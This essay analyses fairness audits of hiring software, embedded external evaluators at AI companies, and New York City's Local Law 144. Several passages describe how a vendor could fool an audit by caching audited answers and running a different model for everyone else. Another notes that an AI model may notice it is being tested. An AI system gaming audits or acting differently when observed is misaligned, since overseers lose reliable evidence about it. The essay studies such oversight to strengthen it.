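Supporters of vague requirements can argue that nobody can train a model to hit a target that doesn't exist yet. This argument has some merit. Suppose an assessor can run only one of two tests on a tool, either for its treatment of women or for its treatment of disabled applicants. If the vendor knows which test is coming, it will work only on that one and achieve half the benefit. If the assessor chooses at random after the vendor has finished, work on either area raises the expected score equally. A vendor that doesn't mind risk will then work on both and, with the right reward, can achieve the full benefit.

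But that is an argument for keeping the choice of test secret, and both possible tests in the example are precise. Secrecy can't help with anything the assessor can't measure. A duty to be "fair" doesn't define fairness, so a company has to adopt a working definition before it can design a product or train its staff.

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, studied how American employers defined their own compliance with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the account of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Act banned discrimination but didn't clearly define it, so organisations had to work out what the word meant and how to measure whether they were complying. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, lawyers and then judges came to regard them as signs that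 an employer obeyed the law, although the statutes didn't explicitly require any of them. Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which the law takes part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motives.

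Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without seriously asking whether it worked. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion, found 0.22 adequate after scrutiny and found 0.20 inadequate, so they deferred to about half of the structures they weighed.

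In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, the company's harassment policy told an employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise complainants protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged both points but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do". Other judges have examined employers' policies more closely. In a 1986 case, an electricity company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented a woman's promotion. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion wouldn't have broken it anyway.

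Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to their policies, even after Krieger and colleagues controlled for the judges' politics, the type of claim and the plaintiff's characteristics. This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited its policies to justify the ruling. The evidence that judges accepted weak policies is stronger than the evidence about how many rulings this changed.

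Either way, this is a serious problem for the idea that a vague standard protects its goal. The general duty in the Civil Rights Act left courts free to look past a company's paperwork, and some did, but many others adopted the employers' own answer to the question Congress had left open. The draft European standard on bias could encourage something similar, since it uses the company's own specification as part of the test for unwanted bias.

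Precise requirements fared better in at least one respect. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that agreements holding employers accountable for goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased the numbers of both groups among managers. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. An employer could game a hiring goal too, for instance by promoting people into jobs with a manager's title and no authority, so a general duty would still be needed to prevent that. But a regulator can enforce such a duty only if it has the staff to investigate and access to the employer's records, so a legislature that chooses the vaguer wording has to provide for both.

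## What an outside audit can certify

Regulators seldom have the staff to examine every hiring tool, so laws and contracts often call for an outside auditor. Suppose an auditor sends 100 applications through a vendor's CV-screening tool, finds that it advances men and women at the same rate, and signs a certificate. The auditor has established only how the tool handled those 100 applications on that day. A buyer will probably also assume that the tool treats other applicants equally and that the vendor will still be running the same software next month.

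Statistics can justify part of that conclusion. If the auditor picked the applications at random, a confidence interval shows how far the result is likely to hold for other applicants. But the interval doesn't account for the vendor changing the tool after the audit, or giving the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get.

### How far a tool can drift after it passes

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair a tool could become after passing an audit. In their model, a company's tool answers yes or no for each person in a fixed dataset made up of two groups. The auditor chooses at most B people and sees the tool's answers for them. The company may then switch to any tool that gives those people the same answers. They measure unfairness as the gap between the two groups' selection rates, so a gap of 0 means demographic parity.

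A company that wants to widen the gap will accept people it had rejected in the favoured group and reject people it had accepted in the other. Let N be the number of people whose answers it could change in this way. Checking one of them fixes that person's answer, but even an auditor who spends every check on these people leaves N − B answers free to change. Each change moves a group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of the group. The gap can therefore grow by at least:

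(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool advances 250 of each. A vendor that wanted to favour men could accept the 250 rejected men and reject the 250 accepted women, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can still rise from 0 to 400/500, or 0.8. For example, if the auditor checked 50 of the rejected men and 50 of the accepted women, the new tool could advance 450 men and only 50 women and still match every answer in the audit.

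Even this is a good result for the auditor, who happened to check only people whose answers the vendor wanted to change. If the auditor had picked 100 people at random, about half of the checks would have gone to other people, and the gap could have reached about 0.9. The auditor also does worse if the sample has to describe the tool accurately. Verma and colleagues give a formula for an auditor who must check equal numbers from each group and measure a gap close to the tool's true gap. With a tolerance of 0.05, the true gap in this example could reach at least 0.895. An accurate certificate partly makes up for this by discouraging companies from submitting a very biased tool.

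The next table applies the basic formula to larger pools of applicants, again with two equal groups and half of each selected.

| Applicants | Checked by the auditor | Gap the vendor could still create |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.98 |

If the vendor is honest, a random sample of 100 applicants is nearly as informative about a pool of 10,000 as about a pool of 1,000. The share of applicants that the auditor checks matters more than the number when the vendor is dishonest, and no auditor has the resources to check half of a large employer's applicants by hand.

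These are worst cases, because the proof assumes that the company wants the widest possible gap and can build a tool that gives any pattern of answers. In experiments, Verma and colleagues restricted the company to two ordinary kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. Such a model can't easily change its answer for one person without also changing it for similar people, some of whom the auditor may have checked. On data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the company could widen the gap by much less than the theory allows. On the defendants' data, which came from COMPAS, it could widen the gap very little once the auditor had checked about 50 people. Auditors generally did better by choosing borderline cases than by choosing at random.

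But a vendor could store the audited applications with their answers, return those answers whenever the same applications came up, and use a different model for all other applications. That would be fraud, but it would take only a few lines of code. An honest vendor has no reason to create a gap of 0.8, though its next update may well create a smaller one by accident. The theorem limits what any certificate can guarantee when the auditor has seen only a set of answers, but it doesn't predict how often either will happen.

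### What else an auditor needs to see

One way around this limit is for the auditor to test again without warning. A vendor that knows which cases the auditor checked can keep those answers fair and change the rest. If new test applications might arrive at any time among the real ones, the vendor can't tell which answers will be checked. The tool that advances 90% of men and 10% of women would be easy to catch, because in a surprise test with ten men and ten women it would typically advance nine men and one woman. Detecting smaller gaps would take far more applications.

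Researchers have studied surprise inspections in other fields. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits of finance, pollution, food, hospitals and other fields for lessons that AI auditors could use. One study of 205 English hospitals found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. Another found that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, though announced ones could be better at finding organisational problems. That makes sense, since inspectors may need to interview managers, who are more likely to be available for an announced visit.

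An auditor can also look for signs that the company has altered its answers for the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cases for which the auditor already knows the right answers. Suppose the CV-screening tool normally advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and gets 180 of these 200 decisions right. To look fair, the vendor changes 20 of the women's rejections to acceptances. If the vendor picks them at random, about 18 of the changes will turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the other two will correct a mistake. The tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and an auditor who expected at least 85% would become suspicious.

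A clever vendor would change the answers it was least sure of, because this would reduce its accuracy less. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a vendor that knows what the auditor is comparing its answers with can always give answers that look both fair and honest, as long as some such answers exist. Auditors should therefore keep their reference data private and avoid relying on public datasets. To audit a hiring tool, they would also need to know which applicants were suitable. If they based this on recruiters' past decisions, the test could flag a tool that was fairer than the recruiters.

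The most direct remedy is to give the auditor access to the company's records. An auditor who can analyse every decision an employer's tool made last year leaves no unchecked cases from that year for the vendor to handle differently. That audit does not cover later decisions, but the auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anybody edits them. A later inspector can then compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. Because vendors update software often, a standard that relied on fingerprints would have to specify which changes require a new audit.

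Every kind of audit that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gave auditors some access to confidential material. AI auditors have often had much less. In a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells automated interview software, the auditor reviewed the documents for just one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Companies usually object that access would expose trade secrets, but there are ways to limit that risk. When NIST tests face-recognition software, companies run their models through a special interface, so NIST can measure the results without making the models public.

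An audit also depends on who selects the material. Raji and colleagues cite a study of the accounting firm PwC's workplace audits, which missed several major violations. The study attributed this partly to managers screening the documents and interviews beforehand.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still prefer not to find problems. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

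The trial covered 473 plants. A random half or so moved to a new system, and the rest carried on as before. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop around.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Other engineers carried out back-checks, which means that they revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
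- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Emissions from plants under the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with those of the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

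The fall in emissions is the most important result because it links honest reports to the goal. The regulator's rules and penalties had not changed, so plants apparently cleaned up because they could no longer count on a favourable report. But the trial can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool, and it does support that, but the back-checks may have mattered just as much. Without them, an auditor on a fixed fee could save effort by making up the figures instead of visiting the plant.

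Other research supports this. According to Raji and colleagues, car owners who can choose their emissions-testing station favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that fails them. Stations with more chances to sell a customer other services were also more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and many people blame this arrangement for the false accounts that came before Enron's collapse. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

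The evidence for changing auditors regularly is mixed. An auditor who knows a company well is more likely to go easy on it, but also understands it better. For AI systems, frequent rotation could be expensive, because it might take a new auditor months to learn how a large company stores its data and trains its models. Training auditors has clearer benefits. Food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

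Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also want an oversight board to monitor auditors and set rules for them, and a register with at least a summary of each audit, open to the public or to people whose requests are vetted and approved. They support accreditation for auditors, perhaps through a professional organisation. They warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from a self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards. They acknowledge that their survey is selective. These features probably depend on one another, because an auditor can't find much without access and may not report what it finds unless it is independent.

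How much of the Gujarat system would carry over to AI audits depends on what the auditor certifies. Back-checks work when two competent people should get the same result, as with an impact ratio. They work less well for a judgement that a tool's error rates are "appropriate", because a second auditor might simply have a different opinion. Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors. New York City's rule for hiring tools requires an independent auditor, but employers choose which one. The bodies that certify management systems are also paid by their clients.

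### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The leading AI companies began to offer outsiders much closer access in the autumn of 2026. Until then, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this approach. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks arise during that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. These three points are sound, though Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was about to become an embedded evaluator.

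In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Evaluators with this access can see training runs and internal records that test questions would not reveal.

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive this access and would publish its findings. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares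 three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
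| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the ban on a veto is new at Anthropic. METR's previous review of the company, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), came out five days after the announcement but under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. The review was quite critical, so the veto evidently didn't prevent criticism in this case. But outsiders can't count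 the reports a company has blocked, and an evaluator may soften a draft to avoid a veto.

Redactions do less damage if readers know about them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The team can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

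Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an audit under tighter conditions. The nonprofit will have six weeks, starting in early December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It notes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

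Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the public will see results only for released models. The public report will therefore omit the part of the work that earlier evaluators couldn't do. This omission is important if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks appear before release. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to do so.

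### Scope, money and independence

OpenAI and the evaluator agree on the subject of each assessment, and the evaluator then has some freedom within it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but this first phase doesn't cover other runs. That is a reasonable place to start, since the largest run may carry the most risk, but a clean report would cover only that run, just as the audit of the CV-screening tool covered only 100 applications.

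Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He welcomes all four choices of evaluator but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get the access each project needs, not the access an employee would have. Anthropic promised METR more, although Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

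The evaluators are also funded differently. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to act as another of its embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

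The Accenture deal fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own criteria for independence, under which an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a major developer. Raji and colleagues found a similar conflict where auditors hoped to sell other services. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and says pooled or government money would be better. In September it wrote that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

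Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

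The criticism about social ties is fair, but such ties are hard to avoid at present. Most people who understand how the most advanced models are trained work at AI companies, used to work there or know people who do. Excluding all of them might leave evaluators who were independent but easy to mislead. METR's critical review under the old terms also counts against the idea that these ties make its staff unwilling to find fault.

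The point about revocable access is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Evaluators are at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it, and the agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

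The new arrangements therefore improve access much more than incentives. Either AI company could choose a friendlier evaluator next time, whereas a Gujarat plant in the new system couldn't replace an auditor whose readings it disliked. Paying evaluators from a shared fund and having someone other than the companies assign them would solve much of this problem, even with only a handful of qualified teams. A modest form of back-check may be possible sooner, because METR and Apollo will both look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's models. If they separately examine some of the same records, any disagreement between their reports will be worth investigating.

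## New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law specifies a fairness metric and requires employers to publish the audit results, so researchers have been able to study what companies do when a legislature chooses the metric.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bans employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit results and the date its use begins. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which qualities the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the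 employer may refuse.

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, one for each of the two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The ratios for the combinations would expose a tool that shut out only Black women. The employer must also publish the number of applicants in each group, so readers can work out how far chance might explain a low ratio. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

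Local Law 144 sets no minimum result that a hiring tool must achieve in an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, included two sample audits in its detailed rule. In one, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", only three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's rate was 0.33 times the men's. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and comply fully with the law. The department confirms in its questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no action in response to an audit. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

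The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Vendors are not required to have their tools audited.

### Who decides which tools count

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The CV-screening tool in the earlier examples qualifies because no person reads the low-scoring CVs.

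But another employer might combine the tool's score with an interview and a reference. If the score counts for 40% of the decision and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If all three count equally, it doesn't, although the software and the applicants are the same. The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to report it to anyone.

### Why the median can hide a gap

The department's first draft of the rule compared groups' average scores for tools that score applicants. The final version uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate.

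Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. But the women's scores are mostly close to the median, while the men's are more spread out, so the top 20 applicants are 15 men and 5 women. If the employer interviews only those 20, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33, but the published audit would still show a ratio of 1.

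In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this problem in real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. The researchers had scores for 77,460 candidates and compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, using the median instead of the real cut-off changed whether some group's ratio was below 0.8.

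In three of the four cases, the ratio was low at the cut-off but not at the median. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. In another of the three, the two ratios were very close, at 0.800 and 0.786. In the fourth case, the median showed a gap that was much smaller at the cut-off. The median was usually a fair guide for this company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, but it is likely to be less reliable for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

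Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells audits under this law. They suggest either averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs or calculating the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. For the group with ratios of 0.85 and 0.75, the average was 0.83 and the share was 65%, so an auditor using the average would have missed the problem too. They recommend reporting several metrics and using the real cut-off when the auditor knows it. That seems the obvious choice for an employer's own tool.

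### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied how many employers publish an audit. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker would. In the autumn of 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. They checked 391 employers, of which 267 were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

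| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. These numbers look low for a city where hiring software is probably common, but a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has. The report may also be hard to find. When the researchers emailed employers, they learned of two audits the students had missed. An employer with no published notice may send notices by email.

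Other explanations would involve breaking the law. An employer might use a covered tool without knowing about the law or before it has found an auditor, or it might hide a bad result. An outsider can't tell these cases from the lawful ones. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

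The audits that the students found were favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Another employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students started, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

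Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, but nobody knows by how much.

### What 116 audits contained

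Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. A report can contain several audits because each audit covers a particular tool and type of job.

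At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, so many audits can include a low one even though only nine of the 386 ratios were low. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone.

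54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1. No ratio should exceed 1, because the auditor is supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Dividing by a lower rate makes the other groups' ratios too high as well. Suppose a tool advances 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. If the auditor divides by the white rate, the Asian ratio is 1.2 and the Black ratio is 0.84. If the auditor divides by the Asian rate, as the rule requires, the Black ratio is 0.7.

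Despite the 54% figure, few auditors made this error. DCI Consulting Group carried out all but one of the affected audits, mostly of HireVue's tools at four employers. The way DCI combined results produced the ratios above 1. The auditor in the remaining case seems to have ignored very small groups when choosing the highest rate. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

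The choice of data caused other problems. Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, but can use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors produced the tool's scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't measure how a tool treats applicants and, with enough applicants, give every group a ratio close to 1.

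Real records can be uninformative too, because the rule allows auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records, however few. The other employers may be hiring for completely different jobs. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The auditor adds 9,800 applicants from other companies, half of them women, where the tool advances 50% of each sex. The pooled ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.99, and the employer can publish that instead of its own 0.5.

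The law sets no pass mark, so each auditor can set its own, and some declared a result as well as reporting the figures. One said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool.

Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool. Others replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to archive reports as they found them. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits.

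### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The department doesn't let auditors guess, for example by using software to infer race from names. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected them all and highest if it had selected them all:

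s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The other sample audit in the department's rule shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250, the rate would be 420 / 640, or 65.6%, and the ratio would be 1.27. The table applies the same method to two other groups in the sample.

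| Group | Known applicants selected | Reported ratio | Range with 250 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American applicants | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

Some figures are above 1 because the method keeps the other groups' rates fixed. In practice, a group with such a figure would become the most selected one, with a ratio of 1, and the other groups' ratios would fall. The smallest group's reported ratio is almost meaningless without an assumption about the 250.

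Under this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants could have been below 0.8. This doesn't mean that 70% really were that low, because the missing applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28%. In the department's sample, about 38 of the 250 missing applicants would be Black. If the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be (170 / 428) / 51.7%, or 0.77, still below 0.8. But people who decline to give their race may differ from those who answer, and Gerchick and colleagues doubted that the mix would be the same.

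Auditors could narrow these ranges without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows whether the tool selected each person. If it selected 125 of the 250, at most 125 rejected people could be missing from the Black total, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to publish results for applicants of unknown race or sex and a range for each ratio. This would take little extra work because it needs no new data.

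### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had relied mainly on complaints, and few people complained. To test the complaint system, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

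The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

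The 17 are potential violations, and a fuller investigation might find that some are not violations. They also can't be used to estimate how many employers break the law. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published an audit, so the sample excluded employers that used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had barely looked for such evidence and most of the test complaints had been misrouted. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview employers or ask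 for a demonstration of the tool.

However, it wouldn't investigate why there were so few complaints, set up a way to find unreported violations, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt still expect more consistent enforcement. They work for DCI, the firm behind most of the ratios above 1, and DCI has an interest in employers taking the law seriously.

The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, predicted more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year, and noted that the department had more money and staff. The alert covers all the department's work, so it is only weak evidence that hiring audits will get more attention. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of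 how automated employment tools affect employees.

Since January 2026, by contrast, Illinois's human rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026). An Illinois employer therefore can't satisfy the AI provisions just by publishing a poor audit result.

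### Violations, avoidance and uninformative audits

Better enforcement would solve only some of these problems, because much of what has gone wrong in New York is legal.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | An employer uses a covered tool but hides the audit | Make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool |
| Lawful avoidance | An employer gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
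| A lawful audit that reveals little | An employer with a ratio of 0.5 publishes a pooled ratio of 0.99 | Require results for the employer's own applicants at its own cut-off |

Gerchick and colleagues proposed the register, which would also give the public one place to look for audits. It would work much better if the law defined the covered tools more broadly, since an employer that has decided its tool is exempt would register nothing. Wright and colleagues want the definition to depend on what the software does rather than on how much weight an employer says it gives the result.

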